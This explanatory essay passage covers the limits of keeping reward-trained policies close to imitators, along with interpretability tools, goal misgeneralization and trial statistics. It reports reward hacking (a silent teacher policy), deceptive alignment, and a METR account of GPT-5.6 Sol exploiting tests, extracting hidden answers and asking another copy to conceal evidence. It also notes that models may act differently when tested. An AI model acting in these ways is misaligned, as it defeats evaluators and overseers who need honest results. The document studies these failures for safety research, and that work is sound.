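K of something is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. U is the goal, such as total reward, and E is the new event. The third term covers the target score v times the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far, a number the program needs in its search for a good enough policy. The constant d covers a small amount of general code.

If Δ were 20 bits, for example, the switch would add as much divergence as making a one-in-a-million action certain. The policy would add this divergence only once and could then pursue reward indefinitely. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how safely the person behaved.

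Extra demonstrations matter only because simple events that were new occur in them, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe. The effect is tiny, because the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

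The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the KL budget. This is dangerous only if the highest rewards come from something the designers don't want, such as tampering with the reward itself, and training is good enough to find the policy.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in conversations with a student. Mixtral, an open model trained to predict text, was the imitator and also wrote the student's replies. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

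The team first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but either the policy found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh it, or the penalty was too high for the policy to start learning. They therefore set a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) on the total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tended to bring an empty reply from the student, which earned the neutral reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher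 did the same less reliably.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the imitator does in only one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

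In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A low average can therefore be misleading, since 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is only about 0.08 nats per token but was enough to change the whole conversation.

This was a small experiment, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the policy had not learned enough. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is annoying but not dangerous. The result also does not confirm the theory's claim that the best strategies for earning reward are generally simple, because silence is not simple as a result of earning a high reward. The experiment does show that a policy can use a small KL budget to push a real imitator into a pattern that its demonstrators would hardly ever have followed.

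### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a more pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps the most plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

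Suppose that two explanations remain for what the person does at a socket:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the plug | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Push it gently | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Force it | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the two would force the plug 0.5% of the time, and reward training could amplify that. The pessimistic imitator never forces it, so any policy with a finite KL divergence from this imitator never forces it either.

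If the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, no action has a higher probability under the imitator than under the person. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second, which is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. Keeping more explanations can make it as likely as desired that the true one is included, but the explanations will disagree more often, so the imitator will also ask for help more often.

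The main practical drawback of asking questions is that someone has to be available to answer them. The questions become rarer over time, because if p is the probability of asking at each step, the sum of p³ over all steps is finite. If that sum were 10, p could exceed 10% on at most 10,000 steps. That could still be a lot of questions for a robot that moves 50 times a second.

Nobody has been able to test the idea, because the exact method requires far too much computation and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. Developers could train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same explanation. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour would limit how far a policy could surpass people, and expect "decently-superhuman"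 performance at best.

### Whether a pure imitator is safe

A developer could also skip reward training and use only the imitator. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor copy of a person, and training pushes it to be indistinguishable from one.

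David Krueger questioned whether imitation is safe in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* People plan, so a network that predicts their decisions well has probably learned to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as they do. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit. Such a network might stop people from switching it off, because staying on helps with almost any long-term goal. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, because small errors in copying a person may be harmless and developers might be able to choose networks that can't plan in this way.

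Cohen and Hutter reply that the network has to fit all its training data at once, so a model in which people act normally in most contexts but plan perfectly in a few special ones is needlessly complicated. Careful human work also doesn't look like perfect planning. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody takes over the world to make sure it is right. If a small change to the network would make it a more accurate model of a person, training will probably make that change.

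This is compatible with the theorem about new events, which Hutter also co-wrote, although the imitator in that theorem could not rule out that a person would suddenly start to pursue reward. A low probability matters much less in pure imitation than in reward training. If a pure imitator gives some inhuman behaviour a probability of one in a million, it will show that behaviour about once in a million opportunities. Reward training searches for such behaviour and can make it almost certain.

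*Deceptive alignment* is a more elaborate worry, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The worry is that the network might contain a planner with its own goal, which recognizes that it is in training and copies people so that training won't change its weights. Once developers deploy the network, the planner would pursue that goal instead.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, to behave this way, the planner would need to represent that its outputs change its weights and that the world continues after the current prediction. Predicting human actions requires neither, so there is little reason for training to produce these representations. Second, during training the planner would only approve the output of the part of the network that predicts people. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually put the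 planner's weights to better use. They concede that the second argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design, particularly on whether the planner and the predictor share weights.

These are good reasons to think a pure imitator is safer than a planner trained on reward. But they are theoretical arguments about extinction. The answer is different for lesser harms, because an accurate imitator of people will also copy their carelessness and dishonesty.

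### When the copy is imperfect

Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitator is good at imitating, but Christiano's objection concerns a machine that cannot match the person exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does.

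By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time. The person never stacks slowly, so KL(robot ‖ person) is infinite for any policy that sometimes does. The person knocks the blocks over 5% of the time, so a policy that always does so has a divergence of only log(1/0.05), or 3.0. A classifier like GAIL's could also immediately identify a slow stack as the robot's, whereas a collapse could be from either. The log loss used in behaviour cloning corresponds to the opposite direction, KL(person ‖ robot), which is infinite for every policy because the robot can never reproduce the person's fast stack. It therefore can't rank the robot's policies.

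People would want a slow, successful stack, which the person never demonstrated. Christiano concludes that imperfect imitation does not guarantee that a machine will avoid what the person would avoid, and that guaranteeing it would not even be desirable here. If the robot were lifting a patient instead of stacking blocks, the closest copy would be the one that always dropped the patient.

He thinks the most sensible response is to go back to maximizing a score. The score could come from inverse reinforcement learning or from a person who rates how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. But this trains the policy on a reward again, with all the risks of a reward that is slightly wrong.

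### How reward training removes restraint

Even if an imitator has copied a person's restraint, later training on reward can remove it. A program that learns Pac-Man by cloning people who always left the ghosts alone will leave them alone too. If it then trains on the game's score, which includes points for eating ghosts, it will soon start to eat them. A KL penalty may delay or limit the change, but the same calculation applies as in the bent pin example. If the clone still eats a ghost once in 1,000 opportunities, and the reward is large enough relative to the penalty's weight β, the trained program will eat ghosts nearly every time.

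The developers could subtract points for each ghost eaten, but they would need to know in advance which kinds of restraint matter. Keeping the policy close to a trusted person's behaviour was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore doesn't cover most of the policies that outperform their experts, because those policies have trained on reward. Cohen and Hutter contrast pure imitators with long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious threat. It is also hard for developers to rely on imitation alone, because people continue to learn on the job for months and years, and current imitators do so only to a limited extent. If developers add a way to keep learning from results, the system is no longer a pure imitator.

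Base language models imitate text from all over the internet, including descriptions of software exploits and ways to cheat in tests. Staying close to such a model is not the same as staying close to a trusted person, even if the model imitates the text perfectly.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In recent tests, a leading language model often raised its score in ways its testers did not intend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a small group of partners in June 2026. On METR's standard set-up for software tasks, the model had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal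 the tests METR would use to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The cheating was frequent enough to make the main result unusable. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left out the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

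A policy that has learned to pursue test results by whatever means work would be expected to behave this way, but the tests do not show how the model came to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Its description of the training does not specify the rewards or mention a penalty for departing from an imitator, so the cheating can't count as a test of Cohen and colleagues' theorem. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. In separate tests of programming work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, although the rate was low.

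OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions. METR found some reassurance in how open the misbehaviour was, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported incidents. But those incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR would therefore be more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

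## Reading a policy's rules and aims from its behaviour

If staying close to a trusted person guarantees so little, people have to judge a policy by what it does. They can watch it work, or query it by choosing a situation and seeing which action it takes. Neither method can cover every situation. If the plug task had ten measurements with 100 possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ situations, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick the most informative situations. These can reveal a good deal about a policy's rules, meaning which action it takes and what that choice depends on. Its aims are harder to infer, because different aims can produce the same behaviour.

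### Situations where the choice matters

A robot arm carrying a plug across a table can drift slightly left or right and still insert it, but once the plug touches the rim of the socket, one wrong push can wedge it. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call situations like the second *critical states*, and propose showing people how a policy acts in them before they decide whether to use it.

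One way to find them is to look for situations where the policy's actions have low entropy, which means that it strongly prefers a few of them:

H(π(· | s)) < t

Suppose the arm has four actions. In mid-air it picks each 25% of the time, for an entropy of 1.39. At the rim it slides the plug 97% of the time and picks each of the others 1% of the time, for an entropy of 0.17. With a threshold t of 0.5, only the rim counts as critical. The other way uses the critic, and compares the best action with the average one:

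maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

If the critic estimates a return of 0.6 for sliding and 0.2 for each of the other three actions, the average is 0.3 and the gap is 0.3. In mid-air, the four estimates are nearly equal and the gap is close to zero.

The entropy test works only if training rewarded the policy for acting randomly where the choice of action makes little difference. Otherwise the policy may act almost deterministically everywhere, and every situation will look critical. Huang and colleagues trained their policies this way but still found the version of the test that uses the critic more reliable. An outside tester could estimate the action probabilities by querying the same situation many times, but usually only the developer has the critic.

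The team first used the video game Pong to test how 72 people recruited online reacted to errors. Most participants saw a small set of critical states assembled by hand, with at most one error in each set. People trusted the policy significantly less if it took a wrong action in one of these states. But their trust did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing, even though its absence was a sign that the policy would miss balls coming from above. Almost half of the people who saw a flawless set still said they would take over in a situation much like one the policy had just handled correctly.

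The main study used two trained driving policies and 60 people. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the second had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw a minute of ordinary driving, and a third saw randomly chosen situations. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy. They also rated that policy as less trustworthy, but the difference was not significant. To avoid showing ten near-identical situations, the researchers grouped the critical states by the activity of the network's last hidden layer, so this version was not a purely black-box test.

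The method can miss important states because its list of critical states comes from the policy or its critic. If a driving policy has never learned that red lights matter, red lights will not appear on the list, and the viewer has to notice that they are missing. The Pong study suggests that people are not good at this.

### Watching a policy in unusual places

Critical states also come from the policy's normal runs. A well-trained policy may take almost the same route every time, so people can learn little from its runs about what it would do elsewhere. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) interrupt a run at a random point and let a second policy steer to an unusual place. They then hand control back to the original policy and show people a video of what it does. The second policy gets there by taking ordinary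 actions, so the situation can always occur in practice.

They tried this in a simple simulated world of four connected rooms. In the first task, the policy had always started in one room during training, and it usually failed when it started in a different one. People recruited online watched ten videos, then saw the policy in the room where it tended to fail and had to pick which of three continuations it had produced. In the second task, they had to predict whether a policy would succeed from a given starting point.

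| Videos shown | Picked the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Runs with critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Runs from unusual places | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The improvement on the first task was statistically significant, but guessing would have scored 33.3%. People therefore learned very little from the unusual runs, and the other videos misled them. One of the wrong continuations always reached the goal, and people who had only seen the policy succeed probably chose that one. The differences on the second task were not significant. Each group had only ten people for the first task and about twenty for the second.

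The steering policy was also written by hand for this small world, and steering would be harder for a learned policy. Frost and colleagues expect the method to fail if the physics changes everywhere. For example, videos of a robot on a dry floor would be little help in predicting how it moves on ice.

### The smallest change that alters an action

Sometimes a tester wants to understand a single decision, such as why the arm pushed when it should have slid. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, look for the smallest change to the situation that would have produced a different action. They describe a situation as a list of factors, some of them numbers and others categories, and measure the distance between two situations as

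d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categories that differ)

where the sum runs over the numerical factors. Starting from the decision in question, their program queries the policy in every situation one unit away. Wherever the action stays the same, it goes on to the neighbours of that situation, and it stops wherever the action changes. The connected set of situations with the same action is the *robustness region*. The nearest situations with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*. The search cannot miss these, because every situation on the shortest path to one of them still produces the original action.

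Suppose the arm slides the plug when the plug is 2 mm off centre. If the action changes once the offset falls to zero, the policy depends on the offset, as it should. If the action changes when the table is grey instead of white, the policy depends on an irrelevant cue.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, the fully trained policy picked the passenger up. The robustness region for that decision contained three situations that differed only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether to pick someone up. In another situation, the taxi needed to drive south. Halfway through training, the policy drove north, and any change to the situation altered that decision. By the end of training, it drove south across a region of 125 situations.

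A large region is therefore a good sign for driving across town and a bad one for picking up a passenger, so someone who understands the task has to interpret the result. In a second simulated world, the method found a policy that correctly moved forward but would have turned one cell further up. This could not be detected from the policy's total reward.

The method needs a deterministic policy, a modest number of discrete factors and the freedom to query it in any situation, including impossible ones. When a region is very large, a shorter version of the search stops at the nearest counterfactuals. With camera images, the smallest change might be a few pixels that mean nothing to a person. The experiments did not measure whether the explanations help people predict what a policy will do.

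### Copying the network into a decision tree

These tools examine a network a few situations at a time. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) instead turns the whole policy into explicit rules. Its method, *VIPER*, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, such as "Is the plug more than 1 mm left of the socket? If so, slide it right."

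VIPER trains the tree in rounds, as in DAgger, with the network in the part of the expert, and keeps the best tree. VIPER also samples each recorded situation in proportion to what the worst mistake there would cost:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the return expected from the network's own action. If V(s) is 0.6 at the rim and the worst action there has a value of 0.1, the weight is 0.5. In mid-air, where the values are 0.50 and 0.49, the weight is 0.01. The rim therefore appears 50 times as often in the training sample, so more of the tree's questions deal with states where the choice of action affects the return. In Atari Pong, with the game described by seven numbers instead of an image, VIPER's tree reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

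Trees are useful because a computer can prove things about them. Bastani and colleagues did this for a 31-node tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of a box must keep a bouncing ball from getting out. All situations that follow the same path through the tree lead to the same action, and the ball travels in straight lines between bounces. The rules of the game and the tree together therefore reduce to linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

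The team had the software search for a starting position in the top half of the box from which the ball would not return there within 40 steps. If there is none, the ball always comes back, and the same argument applies from its new position, so the tree never loses. This check covers infinitely many starting positions, which no number of test games could do.

The software found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues found two ways to fix this: adding a rule at the top of the tree, or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either fix, the software proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

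Their proof for another task, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, was weaker because it covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics.

### Why the proof does not carry over to the network

The original network did not have the fault that the software found in the tree. It could also have faults that the tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it does.

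A proof about the tree does not automatically hold for the network, because the proof covers every situation and the tree matches the network only in most of them. If the two agree 99.9% of the time and disagreements occur independently, an attempt of 190 steps still has a 17% chance of at least one disagreement. A single different action can lead the network into situations that the tree never reached, where nobody has measured how well the two agree. Transferring the proof would require showing that every disagreement is harmless, which means verifying the network itself.

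Measuring how far a small network's inputs can shift before its action changes is possible but slow. Bastani and colleagues made this measurement for a decision tree and a network, both trained on Atari Pong. It took under three seconds per situation for the tree. For the network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and did not finish within an hour in the fifth.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that researchers often confuse building a tree to replace a network with building one to explain it. A replacement should perform well, whether or not it acts like the network. If the tree is meant to explain a network that stays in use, it should copy the network's mistakes too, because a tree that performs better hides the faults people need to find. In Bewley's driving experiments, the two goals favoured different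 trees. The largest trees predicted more than 99.9% of the original policy's actions correctly in unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Bewley also criticises VIPER for using the tree to prove properties of the network. This seems unfair, since Bastani and colleagues claim their proofs only for the tree. But a developer who verified a tree and then deployed the network would make that mistake.

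### When to deploy the tree

Deploying the tree makes sense if it performs as well as the network and a failure would be serious. The inputs must also be meaningful measurements, and someone must be able to state a safety property precisely.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give an idea of how often this is realistic. They trained about 40,000 small policies (trees, linear formulas and very small networks) to imitate larger networks. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the originals. Some also solved Pong, where the team described the game's state with 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, which took 180. A small network offered the best balance between simplicity and reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong.

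A decision tree is a poor fit for a robot that works from camera images, because a question about one pixel means little. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains image-based policies by comparing each new image with typical examples learned from recordings of the policy's behaviour. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it grouped a pipe with a hole in the ground because the policy jumps at both. The network still chooses the actions, so the explanation does not prove that the policy is safe.

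A tree that a computer can easily check may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's deeper trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes, which still scored slightly below the network.

A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to check. In a version of the pole task, the score only required the pole not to fall. The network and its tree both scored perfectly, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling into the upright position. Kohler and colleagues describe designing checks that cover all the risks as an open problem.

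### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Rules describe what a policy does in the situations someone has examined. Knowing its aims would also let people predict what it would do elsewhere. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify these aims by inferring a reward from behaviour, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. A method called *potential shaping* can produce any number of them.

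Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, as long as it is zero once the attempt is over. Now change the reward at each step to

r′ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

The new return is the old return plus the discounted sum of the extra terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), and the rest cancel in the same way until only −Φ(s₀) is left. So

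new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

The starting situation s₀ is fixed before the policy acts, so every policy loses or gains the same amount, and the best policy under the old reward is still the best under the new one. The same cancellation from any later situation s gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged too.

Suppose Φ is 10 whenever the plug touches the rim and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The new reward adds 9.9 when the plug touches the rim, subtracts 0.1 for each further step there and subtracts 10 when the plug leaves. These terms cancel, so the arm acts just as it would if the only reward were for inserting the plug, though someone who read the new reward might think the arm's aim was to touch the rim.

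This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the two rewards lead to the same best behaviour even if someone moves the socket or changes the physics. The same is true of doubling every reward. Ambiguity is more serious when two rewards match in every situation seen so far but differ in a new one. Observing the expert in enough different environments can resolve this if the expert always acts optimally, but people do not always do so.

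### If the expert is not fully rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward R, and the other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only π, and any reward at all will fit it if combined with a suitable planner. Suppose an operator always slides a plug neatly into its socket. There are at least three explanations:

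| What the operator wants | How the operator plans |
|---|---|
| The plug in the socket | Picks the best action for that goal |
| The plug out of the socket | Picks the worst action for that goal |
| Nothing in particular | Slides the plug out of habit |

All three predict the same action in every situation, so watching for longer will not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy.

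They argue that we can't choose the first explanation over the second just because it seems simpler. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both in any sensible explanation produces the opposite explanation and adds only a few symbols to the program. Explanations like the third are even simpler than the sensible one, because they only have to describe the behaviour itself. This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

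To infer what someone wants, an observer has to assume something about how rational that person is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually assume that the expert is close to optimal apart from random slips, so they can mistake a systematic error for a preference.

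Developers know more about a policy they have trained than an observer knows about a stranger, because they know which reward it trained on and that training made rewarded actions more likely. An explanation in which the policy reliably works against its own aim is therefore far-fetched. But they still cannot tell from the reward what the policy will pursue in a new situation.

### The coin at the end of the level

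Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10, for reaching a coin. During training, the layout changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The policy learned to reach the coin reliably.

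The researchers then put the coin in random places. The policy still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. This can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable policy can do much more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

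The reward was correct and given only for getting the coin. But in training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions and the same score, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the policy went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the policy to find it anywhere in tests.

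A little variety in training does not always prevent a policy from learning the wrong aim. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner even after training with the cheese placed at different spots in a small area around that corner, and stopped only when the area was quite large.

In a third experiment, the target in training was a yellow line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, the policy chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour a better guide than shape, so a developer could not have predicted this preference from the reward.

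A policy can also learn to pursue a means to its goal as an end in itself. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a policy for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward.

### The brake light on the dashboard

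Policies that only copy can go wrong in a related way. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings made inside a car, and the images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the network may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light is a much simpler cue. A network that could not see the dashboard would have to learn about pedestrians. Giving an imitator more information can therefore make it worse, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes.

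The recordings fail to expose the problem because the wrong rule fits them almost perfectly. Suppose 1,000 frames contain two stops of 50 frames each, and the light is on whenever the driver braked in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 4 frames out of 1,000, so it predicts the driver's action with 99.6% accuracy. But once the network controls the car, it never brakes for anyone, because the light it waits for comes on only after it has braked.

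*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to its own past actions. The problem arises because the hazard affects both the braking and the light, so the light predicts braking without causing it.

More recordings of the same kind would not help, since the light would be just as good a predictor in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead find the right cause by intervening, either by letting the imitator act in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. They report that the problem occurs in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving, and that their remedy works. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where human drivers looked to direct the network's attention to what mattered to them.

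Training on reward should also correct this mistake, because a car that never brakes soon crashes during training. It would not have helped with the coin, since running to the right earned the full reward in every training level. Training on reward removes only the confusions that reduce the policy's reward during training.

### What varied tests can settle

Langosco and colleagues express the inference from behaviour to aims as an application of Bayes' rule:

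P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

where τ is a recorded run, P(R) is how plausible the aim R seemed beforehand, and P(τ | R) is how likely a policy with that aim would be to produce the run. With the coin at the far right, "go right" and "get the coin" predict the same runs. If the two aims start out equally plausible, they are still equally plausible after 100,000 such levels.

Suppose the coin is now in the middle of the level, and a policy that aims for the coin would run past it in 5% of levels, while one that aims to go right would do so in 90%. Starting from even odds, if the policy runs past the coin once, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of "go right". If it does so in a second level, they become 324 to 1. Two well-chosen tests can therefore provide more evidence than any number of ordinary ones, and can rule out an aim almost completely.

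The two tests cannot establish that the remaining aim is the policy's actual one. The policy might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, which would also fit both results. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish this aim from "go right", and the results supported "go right". But someone had to think of the wall first, because Bayes' rule only compares the aims that testers list. If ten features always occur together in training, there are 1,024 combinations of present and absent features to test, and testers may not have recognised all ten.

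Failures are also hard to interpret. If the player falls into a pit on the way to the coin, the policy may have been aiming for the coin but lacked the skill to reach it. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the player died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin. The difference is easy to see in a game, but when a robot drops a cup, it is not as clear whether the policy lacked skill or had a different aim.

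STACHE offers a more systematic way to vary a situation. If the coin's position were one of the factors it varies, and moving the coin never changed the action, the policy would be ignoring the coin at that moment. Testers would have to repeat this at many points in a level, since even a policy that pursues the coin may have only one sensible way past an obstacle. CoinRun's policy also takes images as input, so someone would first have to convert them into a list of factors.

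All of this assumes that the policy acts in tests as it would in use. If a sign such as an unrealistic file name or an empty road reveals that a situation is a test, a policy could follow one rule when the sign is present and another when it is absent. Testers could only expose this by removing the sign, so they would need to know what it was. METR is concerned about the same problem in a future language model, which might misbehave less in tests because it has learned to avoid detection. Such a model could give the same answers as a well-behaved one in every test.

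## What trials can establish, and what access to internals adds

Developers usually judge a policy by running it many times and counting successes. If certain assumptions hold, these trials can establish a firm upper limit on its failure rate. But the assumptions are easy to break, and a policy that can recognise a test may break them without anyone noticing.

### A perfect record

Suppose the robot arm inserts its plug in 30 attempts out of 30. The policy may be perfect, or it may fail occasionally and have had a lucky run. If it succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A tester can rule out every value of p for which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is the 95% lower bound on the success rate:

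pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without failure | Lower bound on success rate | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 1 in 4 |
| 30 | 90.5% | 1 in 11 |
| 50 | 94.2% | 1 in 17 |
| 250 | 98.8% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1 in 334 |

If a policy succeeds in all n trials, we can rule out failure rates above about 3/n. EXPO-FT passed all 30 trials on each task, which is therefore still consistent with one failure in every 11 attempts. RL-100's 1,000 successes covered several tasks and two versions of its policies, so the 99.7% lower bound on its success rate is for the average over that mixture, and the rate on a single task could be lower.

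One failure in 30 trials lowers the bound from 90.5% to about 85%. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, or they may be tempted to blame the failed attempt on a loose cable and leave it out.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. A policy with a true success rate of 90% will pass 30 trials in a row about 4% of the time. If 40 laboratories each tested such a policy, one or two would probably see a perfect record, and readers would be misled if only those laboratories published.

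Published bounds can also differ because some use one-sided intervals and others use two-sided ones. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula above gives a lower bound of 86.1%, whereas the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2%. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million. At ten seconds per attempt, three million plug insertions would take almost a year without a break.

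### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions match those of use, the policy stays the same, and it acts in the tests as it would in use.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not affect the next and no hidden cause affects them all. Suppose the camera's calibration each morning determines whether every attempt that day succeeds. Thirty successes in one day would then count as one trial, and the lower bound would be 5%. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated in this way when they share a set-up, an operator or one continuous run.

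Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, explain that testers break the assumptions if, for example, they keep running trials until enough succeed, or test while conditions change, such as when the room darkens at sunset. They advise testers to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first attempt.

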